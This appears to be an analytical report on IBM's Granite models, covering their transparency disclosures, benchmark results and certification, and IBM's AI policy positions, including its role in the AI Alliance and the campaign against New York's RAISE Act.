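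IBM signs its Granite models so that users can detect changes to the files. It computes a short fingerprint of a model's files and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check would expose a copy in which an attacker had planted a backdoor. The check can't reveal a fault that was already in the model when IBM signed it.

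IBM's bug bounty, run with the security company HackerOne, pays up to $100,000 for flaws such as new ways around Granite's safety training. IBM uses the findings to generate further training data. Few reports could mean either that the model is robust or that few people looked for flaws.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is the mark most easily misread. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks it uses to develop and maintain AI. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman examined IBM's system for Granite in under three months and found no nonconformities. In an IBM article, Kate Soule, who manages the Granite products, hoped that companies would trust the open models to carry "the same guarantees IBM puts into its products".

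The certificate is evidence that IBM has procedures for handling data, risks and complaints, and that an outside auditor has checked them. But it sets no limit on how often Granite may invent a fact or give dangerous advice. Soule and Bergmann's conclusion that organisations can "confidently build" with Granite 4.0 in high-stakes settings therefore goes beyond what an audit of management procedures can support. A hospital would still need to test the model on its own cases.

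The *IBM Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, lists four ways IBM acquires training data: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data and generating text with other models. IBM trained Granite 4.0 on samples from a 22-trillion-token collection that includes Wikipedia and GneissWeb, IBM's own selection of web text. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, GneissWeb contains 10 trillion tokens, and IBM gave the recipe for it and the software for preparing data to the Linux Foundation. Outsiders can therefore study how IBM filtered the text as well as where it came from.

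The published information about Granite 4.2's training data still has gaps. IBM Research reports that the model was trained on 1 trillion tokens of synthetic code generated by a system called CodeAlchemy. The five kinds of code described in the CodeAlchemy paper, as listed by the data company Kili Technology, total about 490 billion tokens. IBM may have used the same code more than once or added more after the paper. Kili Technology also found no published token count for one phase of training.

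### The Transparency Index

The best outside measure of IBM's openness about its methods is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score since the index began in 2023. The 13 companies it scored averaged 41. Writer, which also sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

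The index has 100 questions, each worth one point. The data, computing power and other resources that went into the model account for 34 questions, the model and its release for 30, and its use afterwards for 36. Seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

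IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost. IBM put the cost of Granite 3 8B at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trying out training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments.

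IBM missed five points, two of which no company earned. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, or published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards. The other three points concerned usage, impact and the acceptable use policy.

IBM's lead partly reflects effort and commercial interest. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and the top three all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers want to know where training data came from. The disclosures are still useful, but the score is for Granite 3.3, IBM's leading model in May 2025, and may not apply to Granite 4.2.

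A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because developers earn points on the index for publishing a result, whatever it is. If one model refused 99% of dangerous requests and another refused half, both developers would get the point for disclosing their risk tests. Transparency helps safety indirectly, by letting other people find problems. IBM made a valuable contribution here as the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat.

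Publishing a model's weights also doesn't make its developer transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, though both release their weights, and scores Writer higher, though it keeps its weights private. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI meant to cover both weights and transparency. It requires developers to release the weights and the full code for training and running the system, and to describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

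Granite meets the weights requirement of the Initiative's definition. The best evidence on the other requirements comes from Wan and colleagues, who credited IBM with describing its data in enough detail to replicate and found that it was the only company to have released code for training and running its model. Granite 3.3 may therefore have met the definition or come close. The evidence for later versions is weaker. A post in *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, noted that a page describing Granite 4.0 as a "Class III Open Model" did not mention the Initiative's definition. Class III is the lowest of three levels in a separate classification and doesn't require training code. Neither that label nor the Apache licence shows that Granite 4.2 meets the definition, so "open-weight" is the safer description.

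### Granite against other models

Granite 4.2 does poorly in independent tests. Its 30-billion-parameter version scored 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many evaluations, according to Opper's *Granite 4.2 30B*. CloudPrice's *Granite 4.2 30B* ranks it 176th on that index. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, but 11% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many fields at expert level. It scored 0% on two recent tests of difficult computer work, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

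This leaves Granite far behind the leading open-weight models. Many of those are much larger than Granite, and the ranking mixes models of all sizes, so it doesn't show how Granite compares with other models of about 30 billion weights. But a company that wants an open-weight model for its hardest work has many better choices.

IBM's own results look much better. The model card reports that the 30-billion-parameter version scored 89% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 57% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. IBM's measurements seem sound where outsiders have run the same tests. It reports 66% on GPQA and 39% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and the independent figures are 64% and 38%. The two sets of results differ mainly in which tests were chosen. IBM reports 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier edition of the test on which Granite later scored zero.

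IBM reports two different scores for the smallest model on τ³-bench, a test of agents that use software tools. The score is 46% on the model card and 66% on an IBM product page. The card labels its figure an average, so the two pages may combine the parts of the test differently.

Granite has done best at following explicit instructions. Soule and Bergmann cite Stanford's HELM evaluations, where in October 2025 Granite 4.0 H-Small beat every other open-weight model on one such test except Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has over 12 times as many weights. IBM doesn't disclose whether the test questions were in the training data, so this result calls for the same caution as those from other public tests.

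### The case for small models

IBM argues that a small model is enough for narrow, repetitive business tasks, such as sorting customer messages, extracting figures from invoices and choosing which program to call. A small model can do these quickly on hardware the company already owns, without sending confidential data elsewhere, and the company can retrain it on its own examples. IBM presents Granite as one part of a system in which a bigger model handles the hard steps.

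The new speech model, which has just 470 million weights, is a good example. IBM Research reports that it can transcribe over three hours of audio in a second on one high-end chip, about twice as fast as the previous leaders. A call centre with thousands of hours of recordings would benefit from that speed, but not from a transcription model's ability to solve physics problems.

Whether a small language model is cheaper overall depends on what its mistakes cost. In an invented example, a small model costs 0.1 cents per task and fails 10% of the time, while a large one costs 5 cents and fails 2% of the time. The small model saves 4.9 cents per task but fails on eight more tasks in every hundred, so it is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than about 61 cents to find and fix. A failure may cost less than that when tagging emails, but it would cost more in a loan decision or a medical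 summary.

Reliability matters even more for agents, which carry out many steps in a row. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. IBM designed Granite 4.2 for agents, yet its overall agentic score was just 0.8 in the independent tests that Opper lists. A company can reduce the problem by checking each step with ordinary software or passing difficult steps to a larger model, but then it has to build and maintain a more complicated system.

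IBM's consulting business also relies on models from outside IBM. On August 13, 2026, twelve days before the release of Granite 4.2, IBM (2026) announced a partnership to build OpenAI's most capable models, such as GPT-5.6, into the platform its consultants use for clients. This fits IBM's advice to combine small models with large ones. It also suggests that IBM does not expect Granite to do the most demanding work, which may be the most valuable part of a project.

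IBM's disclosures do not show how much business work a small model can handle, because answering that requires data on how the model is used. Wan and colleagues note that IBM lacks information from the companies that deploy Granite about how heavily they use it and for what.

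## IBM's policy positions and the AI Alliance

IBM wants governments to regulate AI mainly according to how people use it, though the company has little information about how its customers use Granite. IBM calls this approach precision regulation and has argued for it under its own name since at least 2019. Since 2023, it has also belonged to the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI that lobbies separately.

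### Rules for uses

In January 2020 IBM published a proposal by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, the directors of its policy office. They divided companies into providers, which contribute research and tools, and owners, which train, control or operate models in commercial use. A company can be both. If a bank builds a loan adviser with IBM's tools, IBM is a provider and the bank is an owner. Both would have to test the system, but the bank would also have to ensure that its use complied with discrimination law, and would often have to keep retesting it after launch.

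Each company would first assess the risk, which depends on how much harm the system could do in its intended use, how much it operates without human involvement and how heavily people rely on it. The same software can therefore pose different risks in different places. By this standard, Watson for Oncology was riskier in the Mongolian hospital that followed nearly all its suggestions than in a hospital with its own cancer specialists. High-risk uses would need a detailed assessment that others could audit, while other uses would need only a brief one.

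One of the proposal's five "imperatives" is to scale the rules to the risk. Under the other four, companies would put a named official in charge of AI ethics, disclose what their AI systems are for, explain decisions that significantly affect people, and test for bias.

The proposal was milder on enforcement. Hagemann and Leclerc thought governments could encourage testing through shared standards, without new rules specific to AI. They also suggested that companies certified to recognised standards might receive some protection from liability. Such protection would give a lot of weight to certificates like the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate IBM holds for Granite, although it covers only procedures.

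In May 2023, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer told a US Senate subcommittee that it would be "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications (Montgomery, 2023, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*). She compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and said the rules for those products depend on their use, not on the wrench. She also asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses, and to make developers disclose how they built their models, how well the models perform and what data they trained them on. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability (Akin Gump, 2023).

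The wrench comparison works well for lending or hiring, where a company decides to use the system, can test it on its own cases and answers to a regulator. It works less well if a model can help an anonymous user write malicious code or make a weapon. No bank, hospital or other regulated organization is involved in that use, so the developer may be the only company able to reduce the risk in advance.

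In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, written that June, Montgomery (2023) added that federal law should override state laws on similar matters. She wanted government agencies to enforce the rules and opposed letting individuals sue under them. She also saw no need for a new liability system, since courts could apply existing law. However, she did not want AI to receive the legal immunity that US law gives websites for what their users post.

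### Facial recognition

IBM applied its approach to facial recognition before it published the general proposal. In *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, Montgomery and Hagemann argued against blanket bans because the term "facial recognition" covers several technologies. Face detection finds a face in a picture without identifying anyone. Authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when someone unlocks a phone. Matching searches for a face in a database and is the kind that police use.

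A hypothetical example shows why face matching needs stricter rules. Suppose the software wrongly identifies two different people as the same person once in 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up a phone would have a 0.001% chance of unlocking it, but a police search of a million faces would produce about ten false matches, each of which could make an innocent person a suspect.

Montgomery and Hagemann proposed limits suited to each use. Companies would generally need consent to authenticate people, and the United States would control exports of matching systems. Police forces would report regularly on their use of the technology and have people check its results. No one would be allowed to use it for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

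IBM's own product did badly in the Gender Shades audit by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft. Consumer Reports gives its error rate as almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. The audit tested whether software could tell a person's sex from a photograph, so it did not measure false matches in police searches. It showed how an average can hide a high error rate for one group. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set, and the software had a 35% error rate for them and 1% for everyone else, its overall error rate would be only 2.7%. IBM designed its fairness library, AIF360, to expose such gaps between groups.

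On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress about racial justice. In the letter, IBM (2020) announced that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for AI used by the police to be tested for bias and for those tests to be audited. The words "general purpose" did not rule out specialised products, and IBM planned to keep supporting existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

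The withdrawal went further than any regulation IBM had asked for, because IBM stopped selling a general-purpose product, even for harmless uses, instead of restricting how customers could use it. Krishna did not call for a ban, but he asked for a national debate on "whether and how" police should use the technology. The earlier essay had discussed only how they should use it. IBM's reasons for leaving are hard to separate, since Montgomery later told the Senate that the company's AI ethics board was central to the decision and had considered both the technology's risks and the public debate.

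### Has IBM's position changed?

Krishna has recently put less emphasis on new duties for companies. In October 2025, in Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he said he was sorry that Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Asked which AI regulations the federal government should impose, he named no new ones and pointed to existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance, which he thought could stop outright misuse.

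In May 2026, when the government was examining companies' models for national security risks, Krishna called for a middle way between too much regulation and too little. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he accepted such reviews if they took "a few days or a few weeks" and did not become "a bloated bureaucracy". On June 2, in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) praised President Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity and stressed the need to secure open-source software.

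These statements can be read as IBM's old position in new circumstances. In 2023 Montgomery had already asked for federal law to override state law, and Krishna told Axios he wanted federal legislation. He also told Fox Business that bank regulators had always intended to regulate the uses of AI, which amounts to precision regulation. His silence on impact assessments does not prove that IBM has abandoned them, because a short interview about current politics would not cover a full legislative programme.

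IBM's later positions can also be read as a retreat. Montgomery wanted federal rules to replace state rules, but the moratorium would have held back state laws without replacing them with comparable federal duties. She told senators that companies should be required to assess high-risk systems. Two years later, IBM's chief executive answered a question about new regulation by listing existing laws. He also accepted government model reviews, which fits badly with the wrench comparison because such a review examines the tool before anyone has chosen a use for it.

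IBM still supports regulating uses of AI, but its public demands on companies have weakened since 2023. The reviews are an exception to this principle, but IBM did not propose them. Krishna was responding to scrutiny that had already begun, and mostly asked for it to be quick.

### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI, in which IBM has a commercial interest through its Granite models. The coalition had more than 140 member organisations after a year and more than 180 by June 2025, when the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profit bodies. By 2026 it had over 200 members, including companies, universities and research groups.

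One of the bodies is a research and education lab with the tax status of an American charity, which limits its lobbying. The other is a trade association, which can lobby more freely. IBM's director of AI open innovation, Anthony Annunziata, became founding co-chair of both, alongside a representative of Meta. In 2026, when it announced its largest project, the AI Alliance called him its chairman.

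That project, Project Tapestry, is meant to let institutions in different countries train a shared model. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who advises the Alliance, argues that open weights alone give most of the world no say in how a model is made. A country can download and adapt Granite, but IBM has already chosen the training data and the design.

In Tapestry, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the resulting weights. The system merges the copies, and training continues from the merged model. The simplest kind of merging averages each weight, so 0.4 in one copy and 0.8 in another become 0.6. Between merges, each copy adapts to its own site's data, and if the copies become too different, their average may work poorly for everyone.

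The first results came out on September 1, 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. Merging half as often, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. But merging more often means sending the model more often. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes, so sending one copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes eight minutes.

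Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. But when a site lost its connection, the others could continue training.

The researchers also continued training a model on culturally grounded text to see whether it would adopt local values. Its answers to values surveys changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A government that relied on such a survey could therefore believe the model suited its citizens, when people using it would notice little difference. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing this result, since cultural adaptation is one of Tapestry's main selling points.

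Even when a hospital's records stay in place, the weights it shares could expose them to the inference attacks covered by IBM's robustness toolbox. The trials also fall far short of Tapestry's goal of a model more capable than any other. The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt one at the largest scale no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

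### The campaign against the RAISE Act

The Alliance's trade association also fought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. These developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also bar them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon made with the model's help that killed or seriously injured 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage.

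In a letter to legislative leaders on June 10, the AI Alliance association (2025) called these duties unworkable, especially for open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people decide how to use them. The association argued that a developer could not predict every later use and should not be held responsible for harm it could not prevent. It expected companies to withhold large open models from New York, leaving startups with worse or more expensive ones. It also objected to regulating models by the amount of computation used in training, which it considered a poor proxy for risk because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from less computation.

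The association began running advertisements on November 23, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) reported for The Verge that the campaign had probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people. The advertisements warned that the law would "stifle job growth" and slow an industry with 400,000 jobs, a much broader claim than the letter's case about open models. Field asked nine of the Alliance's member universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. Another group, the American Innovators Network, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills.

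Encode, a group that supported the bill, answered the main objections. It said developers would only have to test for a few extreme dangers, not foresee every misuse, just as makers of cars and medicines assess risks without being able to list them all. The security rules covered only models still under the developer's control, and the bill did not make developers responsible for other people's modified versions. Encode also answered the argument that the law should treat models like electricity or motors, saying that a model can itself produce malicious code or help someone develop a biological weapon.

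Encode's reply refutes the claim that developers would have to forecast unlimited uses. The association had a stronger argument about open models, because of the ban on risky releases. A company can withdraw a closed model or block an abusive user, but it cannot recall downloaded weights or stop people from training away the safeguards. The developer of a very capable open model would therefore have had to show that it was safe even without safeguards. This might have stopped some releases, though supporters could reasonably answer that it should if the risk was mass death.

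The association's objection to the computation threshold is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the association wanted. The threshold misses dangerous small models and covers some harmless large ones. However, it only determines who must carry out an assessment, which is then based on the model itself. Without some simple cut-off, the state would have to examine every model to decide which ones need an assessment.

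Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum, she criticised the original for broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Her criticism resembled the Alliance's, but so many groups lobbied her that nobody can say how much the Alliance's campaign mattered. The bill's sponsors also secured stronger rules on reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

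New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It no longer bans risky releases, and its maximum fines are a tenth of what they were. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps a computing threshold despite the Alliance's objection, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. The plan's security requirements apply only to unreleased model weights, which leaves room for open models. Universities doing academic research are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In November 2026 the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law,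 EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

An IBM employee helped lead the association, but its letter and advertisements are not statements by IBM. In them, the association argued, as IBM does, that responsibility belongs with whoever controls how AI is used. But the association dismissed the bill's safety reports as "busy work", whereas Montgomery had asked Congress to make developers disclose technical information about their models.

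### IBM's own commitments

IBM itself was one of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under both, the heaviest safety duties apply only to the most advanced models.

Granite models are probably too small for the New York law to cover. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on all 22 trillion tokens in the collection that IBM sampled for Granite 4.0, would need about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the law's threshold. IBM has far more than $500 million in revenue, but the law would not require it to publish a risk plan for a model of that size. The law places the heaviest burden on companies such as OpenAI, whose models IBM's consultants build into their work for clients.
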